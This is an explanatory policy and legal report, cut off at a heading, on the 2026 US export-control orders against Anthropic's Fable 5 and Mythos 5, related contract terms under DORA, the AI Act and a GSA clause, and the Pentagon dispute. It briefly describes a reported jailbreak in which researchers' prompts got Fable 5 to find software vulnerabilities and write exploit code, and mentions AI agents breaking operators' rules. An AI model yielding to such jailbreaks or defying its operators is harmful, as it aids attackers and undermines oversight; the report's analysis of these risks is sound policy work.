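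On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

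HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter did not forbid Americans to use them, so a company with better records might have cut off only some of its customers. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

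Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

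A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

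### What the government was worried about

The first letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It gave no evidence of this risk. Anthropic said the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

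Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon was well placed to find the problem because it was Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it issued the letter only after the company refused.

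An official gave Curi a somewhat different reason. The official said that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Each of these concerns calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with better safeguards, and officials could reduce the risk of diversion by vetting users. If federal agencies needed time to protect their computers, only a delay would help, whoever the users were. The June letters included all three remedies to some extent but did not specify which problem each was meant to solve. Other developers therefore had little basis for judging what might lead to a similar order against them.

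Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only what attackers could get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The company said that no frontier developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

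These comparisons are strong evidence against the claim that the reported jailbreak was itself a serious danger. They don't rule out a worse one, and Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

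More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* put the number at more than a hundred. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from the people who find and repair security flaws. Many worked for companies that wanted to use the models, but they also knew the field, and they raised a real problem. Restricting access stops defenders as well as attackers unless officials can tell them apart.

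Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. He thought the government's legal authority was plausible but called the letter "standardless". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that few facts were public and urged Congress to write a framework.

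Under Secretary Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and that CAISI was the part that made such assessments. The government has not published the assessment, so outsiders can't check it against Anthropic's tests.

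### Is using a model an export?

The first letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence users.

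A model's weights are the clearest case of something a company could export, because sending a copy abroad transfers technology that the recipient can run without further help. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, just as Chinese companies that rent computing power in Malaysia never import the chips.

The legal dispute depends on the difference between licensing a copy of a model and giving access to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the export rules for foreign nationals inside the United States. Under these rules, a company exports technology if it "releases" the technology or its source code to a foreign person. The essay points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that merely having the opportunity to see technology was not a release. An AI user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

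The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules on foreign nationals in the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review sees little reason to give the possibility of distillation more weight.

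Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for an attack tool, might count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. That would support controlling dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, however, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which is the factual question the two sides disputed.

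The order's geographic reach is even harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users connected with a limited group of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer or a British engineer working for Anthropic in California. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to support a worldwide requirement.

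The case for government control would be stronger if a developer planned to give a foreign company its own copy of a frontier model. Officials could more easily call that an export. They would also have more reason to act beforehand, because a developer can close a user's account but may be unable to recover a copied model. The June order applied to both copies and remote use, but it mainly affected remote use, where the legal authority was weakest.

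### Little right to be heard

Kessler testified that an is-informed letter, unlike an ordinary licence application, does not need sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and this one had not gone through interagency review. That makes the letter useful in an emergency but removes a chance for another department to ask whether a worldwide ban was necessary.

Four members of the US House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, had already written to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their view, the Export Control Reform Act required before the department controlled an emerging technology. The Act mentions informing a person of a licence requirement as an interim control, which supports the government's choice of a letter. But the same provision refers to technologies that the government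 has already identified through a process involving several agencies and a public comment period. A court would have to decide whether the department could skip that process.

The Act gives an affected company few ways to get such a ruling. Congress exempted most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to take public comments on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It generally can't challenge a decision solely on the grounds that the evidence was weak or the remedy excessive, which were Anthropic's main complaints.

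Export regulations let companies appeal many administrative actions to the under secretary, but Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler, who held that post, to overrule a letter signed by his own boss, Lutnick. Anthropic could also have applied for the licences, and the letter explained how, but it would have needed permission to serve customers whose nationality it did not know.

Anthropic negotiated instead. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, with the national cyber director present, and the two sides talked almost daily. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may get companies faster results than litigation. That is probably right, since few companies could wait months for a judgment while their best product was unavailable. But a settlement leaves the limits of the government's power untested, so the next company to receive a letter will have to negotiate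 under the same uncertainty.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and legal-technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may find that there is nothing left to decide.

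In an August letter, five members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration what process a company could expect in future, including notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines, protection for confidential information, and reconsideration or appeal. They also asked how officials kept records when they informally requested changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. The senators supported government action against dangerous models but objected that developers and customers had no public rules to plan around.

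### Approving customers without reading their contracts

The 26 June letter let the government directly control which organisations Anthropic could deal with. Organisations on the list could use Mythos 5, but foreign use by any other organisation still required a licence. This power was stronger than most powers competition authorities have over contracts, and the department took only two weeks to use it.

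There is no public account of officials examining Anthropic's contracts with the approved organisations. They appear to have judged the users by who they were, and Axios reported that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards against diversion. Officials could have learned from the contracts whether a customer could share access with subcontractors, how long Anthropic kept records of the customer's activity, and how quickly Anthropic could suspend the account. These terms would matter even for a reputable company, because an employee or an intruder could misuse its access.

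Officials may have known some of this from their talks with Anthropic. The company had already published one relevant term, a requirement to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Officials may also have thought that knowing a customer was a power company or a federal agency was more useful than knowing the wording of its contract. That is a reasonable way to choose a first group of users under time pressure, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent list.

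Anthropic's three commitments resemble safety terms in a private contract. The promise to report malicious activity is an incident-notice duty, but the notice goes to the government, while CoreWeave's contracts require notice to the other party. The promise to address security risks is a general duty of care. The promise to work on release protocols is closer to an agreement to negotiate, because it leaves open whether Anthropic must delay a release if officials object.

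The parties have not published detailed terms. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and copies of its new safeguards for officials to test. It is unclear whether the department considers all of these part of the agreement or only the broader promises in the letter.

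Enforcement depends entirely on the department. Spencer Fane points out that the 30 June letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The government thus gained something like a right to suspend access at its own discretion, whereas CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service only on listed grounds. The government's power is useful if a model suddenly proves dangerous, but officials could also use it over an unrelated disagreement.

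### What happened to existing customers

Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A provider does not have to break the law to honor such a right. Legion's claim was against the government, and even a well-drafted contract would probably have given it compensation or a way out of the contract rather than continued access.

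Most contracts do not seem to have been written for this situation. Spencer Fane explains that service agreements usually offer credits for short outages and allow termination over long failures, and that an 18-day suspension fell between the two. It was also unclear whether a "force majeure" clause, which excuses a party from performing because of events beyond its control, covered a government order aimed at one model.

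The firm advises customers to address such orders explicitly in their contracts. A contract could require the provider to tell customers promptly about an actual or threatened directive, reduce their fees and help them move to another model. It could also specify whether a stricter safety filter counts as a material change to the service. A developer that must compensate customers for every new filter has a reason to delay one, but if the contract doesn't limit such changes at all, customers cannot rely on what they bought.

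Customers may also have to collect more information about their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that both developers and customers should consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A multinational company could be allowed to use a model in its New York office but not to let a Canadian employee there see it.

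Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also affected, because those companies offered Fable 5 through their clouds. Anthropic could not restore access there as quickly as on its own services. A cloud customer might have a contract only with the cloud provider, which had received no order and could not resolve the dispute.

The senators feared that companies at home and abroad would switch to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn without warning. Switching could weaken safety if the Chinese models had fewer safeguards. It could also weaken safety if their weights were freely available, because nobody could cut off a user who had downloaded a copy. The senators noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. But investors may have expected only a short-term gain, and 18 days without Fable 5 is little evidence about which models customers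 will choose in the long run.

### OpenAI's staged release

As far as is known, OpenAI accepted a restriction on GPT-5.6 without receiving an export-control letter. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, it limited the model to a small group after discussions with the administration. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, which said the government had asked for a limited release to "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The developer called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

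Accounts differ on who chose the partners. The senators describe a system of "government-approved users", and Spencer Fane also says OpenAI released the model only to approved customers. OpenAI's wording could mean that it picked the partners and gave officials their names. If so, the government knew who would have access but had no formal veto over each user.

The request had no stated legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused one. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". When companies know this, an informal request can work nearly as well as an order, and it leaves less for a court or a journalist to examine. Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

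| Arrangement | Who decides on users | Legal force | What officials are known to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter to Anthropic | Commerce Department, through licences for foreign use | Criminal and civil penalties | The model's safeguards and risk of diversion |
| Second letter to Anthropic | Commerce Department, through a list | Same penalties for foreign use outside the list | Listed organisations and safeguards against diversion |
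| GPT-5.6 release | Unclear; officials knew the names | None stated | The model's abilities |
| Testing agreements | Developer | Voluntary agreement | The model before and after release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer and government together | Voluntary | Cyber abilities of the most advanced models |

### Testing agreements and the executive order

Federal testers had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for almost two years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, made agreements with both companies to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require publication of the results. They gave officials better evidence of a model's abilities than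 a customer contract would, but they did not give NIST a right to block its release.

Pre-release tests also did not protect a developer from another part of the government. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. The Commerce Department restricted it three days after launch. The jailbreak may have been new information, and a good regulator should be able to change its decision. But developers have less reason to agree to a test if a favourable result gives them no assurance.

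President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the order's official text, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

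Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of licensing or prior clearance for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them. The order did not clearly forbid this, because section 3(c) disclaims licensing power only under that section, another section preserves agencies' existing powers, and the department relied on export law. The order also says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so Anthropic could not have used section 3(c) by itself to defeat the licence requirement.

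A voluntary system leaves out any developer that refuses to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials might define covered models too narrowly or need more than 30 days to find a problem. The classified test measures cyber abilities, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons or resists its operators' control.

Agencies finalised the voluntary framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had still not published it. Without the text, a customer cannot tell how officials and developers select trusted partners or what a company can do if it is excluded.

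NIST's centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has since helped write ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before resuming work, and notifying the government. A developer could write these practices into its contracts, but the guidance does not require it to.

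By December 2026, the administration was relying on another voluntary arrangement, an accord with six companies on internal controls. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor's contract could be an important source of evidence about a model, but none of the milestones announced at the meeting requires the companies to submit customer contracts or get approval for their users.

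### TikTok's algorithm and the Chinese contract rules

Two governments can each have a legal reason to examine the same technology contract, as with the licence for TikTok's recommendation algorithm. A 2024 American law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's US business or face a ban. The law also barred ByteDance and the US business from continuing to cooperate on operating the algorithm. In September 2025, President Trump declared that a proposed joint venture met the law's requirements. The venture took over in January 2026, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent.

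ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture, which was to retrain it on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The arrangement's legality under American law depended partly on terms such as who could change the algorithm, inspect the code and approve updates. Some members of Congress worried that a licence would leave ByteDance with too much influence. The administration's order described security conditions, including monitoring by trusted American partners, but the parties have not published the licence.

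China reviews such contracts more directly. In 2020, it added certain personalised recommendation technologies to its list of restricted exports. To export a restricted technology, a company must first apply to the commerce authorities, who consider the technology and its trade effects. If they agree in principle, the company may negotiate the substance of the deal and sign a contract. It must then submit the signed contract with its licence application, and the contract takes effect only when the authorities issue the licence.

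For restricted technologies, companies notify officials in advance and give them the contract's text. Officials can raise concerns about the deal at the first stage, before the parties have settled the terms. Their second check formally covers whether the contract is authentic. For unrestricted technologies, companies generally only have to register the contract, and its validity does not depend on registration.

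Chinese officials said in September 2025 that their understanding with the United States on TikTok included licensing the algorithm, and that Beijing would review the technology export under Chinese law. Neither government has said which clauses its officials read or whether they demanded changes. American officials were concerned about users' data and Chinese influence over what Americans saw, and Beijing wanted to control the export of a valuable technology, so the review had little to do with AI accidents. Chinese officials could use the same procedure to see a frontier-model licence before it took effect, if the model or its underlying technology were on the restricted list.

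## Where does the law already prescribe contract terms and check them?

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must tell its supervisor when it plans to buy an important technology service, and its contract with the supplier must contain certain clauses. The act aims to keep financial firms running when their computer systems fail. It covers a bank's use of a frontier model in much the same way as its use of rented data storage, though legislators did not write it with frontier models in mind. DORA probably gives officials a more regular view of AI contracts than any other law in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

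### The EU's rules for financial firms

DORA has applied since January 2025 to about 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and payment companies. It regulates their contracts for "ICT services", which are digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. Access to a model over the internet easily fits this definition. If a bank downloads an open model once and runs it on its own machines, the definition may not apply, because no one is supplying an ongoing service.

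Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of all its ICT contracts and give it to its supervisor on request. The firm must mark the contracts that support a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure or poor performance would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. It must also inform the supervisor "in a timely manner" of any planned contract for such a function. This is a mild form of prior notification, because Article 28 sets no waiting period and the firm does not need approval before it signs.

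The register consists of 15 standard templates, which record who the supplier is, what it provides, where it keeps the data, how much notice each side must give to end the contract, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. The templates do not reproduce the contract, so a supervisor who wants to read a model's use restrictions has to ask the bank for the text. Supervisors can make such requests as part of their routine work.

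Article 30 prescribes the clauses. Every ICT contract must describe the service, say where the supplier will process data, and set out termination rights. It must also oblige the supplier to help the firm when an incident occurs and to cooperate with the firm's supervisors. A contract for a critical or important function needs several more terms, including:

- precise performance targets;
- a duty to report any development that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them;
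- security measures and contingency plans, which the supplier must test;
- a right for the firm, its auditors and its supervisor to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents;
- a transition period long enough for the firm to switch suppliers or do the work itself.

### A bank that uses a frontier model

Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service to decide which suspicious payments to hold. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, so the bank would probably have to treat this as a critical or important function. It would tell its supervisor about the planned contract, enter Amazon in the register as its direct supplier, and make sure the contract contained the Article 30 clauses.

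It is less clear whether Anthropic counts as a subcontractor. The register has a template for subcontractors that underpin a critical service, and the bank could not run this service without Anthropic's model. But Amazon hosts the model on its own machines, so Anthropic might say it supplies a product to Amazon and does no work for the bank. If the bank did treat Anthropic as a subcontractor, Amazon would need a flow-down clause to pass on the duties only Anthropic could perform, such as explaining why a new version of Claude had begun to miss suspicious payments.

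The prescribed clauses would improve on what AI companies normally offer. Many of the main AI vendors reserve the right in their standard terms to end the contract whenever they like, according to research summarised in Solicitors Journal (2026). They also often treat a government order as force majeure, although the customer usually has to keep paying. A bank could accept a vendor's right to end the contract at will for a critical function only if the contract also gave the bank notice and a transition period.

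A European bank that had followed DORA would at least have had an exit plan when Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, although a transition clause would not have kept the model available. DORA is most useful when a bank suddenly loses a model it depends on.

DORA does much less to address a model that keeps working but does something dangerous. None of the Article 30 clauses requires anyone to test a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The right to inspect covers the service the bank buys, so a bank's auditor probably could not use it to examine how Anthropic trained Claude. Supervisors would also judge the answers by their effect on the bank and its customers, since that is their job.

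### The 2024 trial and the critical suppliers

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities tested the register with 1,039 firms in 2024, before it became compulsory. They ran 116 data checks on almost 1,000 of the firms' registers, and 6.5 per cent passed them all. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, and most of the errors were missing entries in compulsory fields. The firms had volunteered and were working to a tight timetable, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of later registers. But it suggests that a new register of AI contracts would need a trial period, even if the companies filling it in were large and used to regulation.

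The authorities use the registers to find suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. They published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. The 19 companies on it include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data-centre owner Equinix, and the financial data company Bloomberg. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, including contracts, and inspect the supplier's premises. It can also recommend changes to the supplier's terms for financial firms if those terms could create a single point of failure or spread a breakdown across the sector. A supplier that obstructs an information request or inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

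The supplier can reject a recommendation but must say so and explain why within 60 days. The overseer can publicise an inadequate answer. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. These powers come close to content review, but officials enforce them through the supplier's customers and can use them only to protect the financial system. An overseer could object to a clause that let Amazon withdraw a widely used model overnight, but would have trouble showing that the lack of a test for biological-weapons knowledge threatened the stability of banks.

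### American bank examiners

The United States has had a simpler arrangement since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank pays another company to do certain work, federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the start of the service, whichever comes first, so the regulator usually learns of the contract after it is signed.

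The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical and similar work. A language model that prepares customers' statements would fit that description better than one that writes marketing copy. The Act prescribes no contract clauses. In 2023, federal regulators published non-binding guidance on what banks should negotiate with suppliers, including audit rights and incident notices.

Regulators have imposed one safety duty directly on suppliers. Since 2022, a company that provides services covered by the Act has had to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a computer-security incident likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. The duty applies whatever the contract says, so nobody has to check the contract for it.

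American examiners can also examine a supplier that nobody has designated as critical. In 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Amazon let them read certain documents on its own laptops but not take any away. A legal right to examine a supplier may therefore give examiners less access than expected if the supplier has little experience of being supervised.

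### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies a component, tool or service for it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider is normally the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure.

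A bank that built its own credit-scoring system on a frontier model would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would need an agreement with the model's developer, which might include safety terms covering the model's known weaknesses, accuracy test results, and advance warning of changes.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish their tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The agreement requirement seems hard to apply to open models, because thousands of companies may download one without contacting its developer, who could hardly sign an agreement with each of them. A standard document published with the model might be enough, but Article 25(4) does not say so.

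Compute contracts are another doubtful case. The Act's preamble gives model training, testing and integration as examples of what suppliers may provide. A cloud provider that only rents out machines could argue that it does none of these, although the words "tools" and "services" are broad enough to include it.

The parties do not have to file the agreement with an authority or get it approved. National regulators could ask to see it when they check whether a high-risk system complies with the Act. However, the Act's main list of fines does not mention Article 25, so the penalty for having no agreement seems to depend on national law. The parties decide what information is "necessary", and a small company might have to accept whatever a large developer offered.

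The AI Office can help smaller companies by recommending voluntary model terms that are free to use, but it does not appear to have published a final set. It has more time to do so because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25(4) does not oblige anyone to sign an agreement until the rules apply.

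The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, it would support research, expand data-centre capacity in the EU and push public buyers towards European cloud providers. The article mentions no new clauses for contracts between AI developers and their suppliers, so the proposal seems more likely to affect which suppliers public bodies choose than the safety terms in their contracts.

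### The US government's clause for language models

The US government has little power to write contracts between private companies, but it can decide the terms on which it buys. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, issued a standard clause for large language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is an important feature, and government data will go into or come out of the model. It does not apply to systems that a contractor uses only internally, or to commercial products in which the language model is incidental.

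The clause requires contractors to notify the government of several kinds of event:

| Event | Deadline for telling the government | Why it may matter for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days beforehand | The agency has time to test the new model |
| The developer retires a model | 5 business days after the developer's notice | The agency can look for a replacement |
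| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor learns of it | The agency can ask for a correction or stop using the model |
| An incident affecting government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | The agency can limit the damage |

The 30-day notice is the most valuable of these for safety. A new version of a model may behave differently from the one an agency tested, and few customers have a right to a month's notice. Separate rules cover emergency changes and declines in a model's safety or performance. The duty to report incidents is narrower, since it concerns government data in the model. If a model attacked an outside company without exposing any of this data, the contractor might not have to report the attack as an incident.

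Many contractors build products on a model they do not control, so they can meet these deadlines only if the developer tells them what has happened. The clause requires contractors to pass certain duties to subcontractors that handle government data while developing, deploying or running the AI. Contractors must also check that these subcontractors can protect the data, but may rely on the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audits. A contractor remains responsible even when the developer is at fault, so Legal 500 advises contractors to update their supplier agreements.

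The government can shape a private contract that its officials never see, as it can with export-licence conditions. How well this works will depend on bargaining power. A small software company may struggle to get a special notice clause from OpenAI or Google, and might have to choose between giving up federal work and making a promise it may be unable to keep.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have put the clause in all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, these included AI that a contractor used in its work, even if the government was buying something else. Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It was much narrower, covering only language models that processed government data. It also protected trade secrets, limited what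 a contractor might owe for shutting down a system, and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties in the June draft would still flow down through a language model's whole supply chain, including to companies with no part in the main contract. The final clause appears to have limited these duties to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that sold a model to a contractor but never received any of the data might now be exempt, even though it would know more than anyone about the model's faults.

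The clause mostly protects the government's data and its freedom to change suppliers. Contractors may not train models for other customers on government data without permission, and when the contract ends they must delete the data and any model weights fine-tuned for the government. The government also gets a licence to use the model. Legal 500 does not discuss whether a developer can still forbid particular uses under that licence, which was the main issue in a much more public dispute.

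### The Pentagon and Anthropic's use restrictions

The Department of War has used its position as a customer to get safety terms removed from contracts. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept the provision.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew about these restrictions when it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern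 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new department-wide platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

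Anthropic based its case partly on what its model could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

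Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor could have a veto over the department's operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, defends this position. It argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a technology that missions depend on. Another argument is democratic: voters can remove a government whose rules on surveillance or weapons they dislike, but they have no say in a company's terms of service.

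Both arguments have some force. Anthropic was the better judge of whether Claude could do the work reliably, but the government had a stronger claim to decide whether the military should do that work at all. A clause could have separated these questions, for example by prohibiting a use until the model passed an agreed test. The parties exchanged several drafts, but the court's account does not show whether they considered such a clause.

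The restrictions were also weaker than the public argument suggested. They were only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the department's systems. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a violation only through a leak, an official's admission or a report from another contractor. But the restrictions could still have mattered inside the department, because government lawyers who objected to a use could have cited them.

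After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

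### Two courts and two definitions of risk

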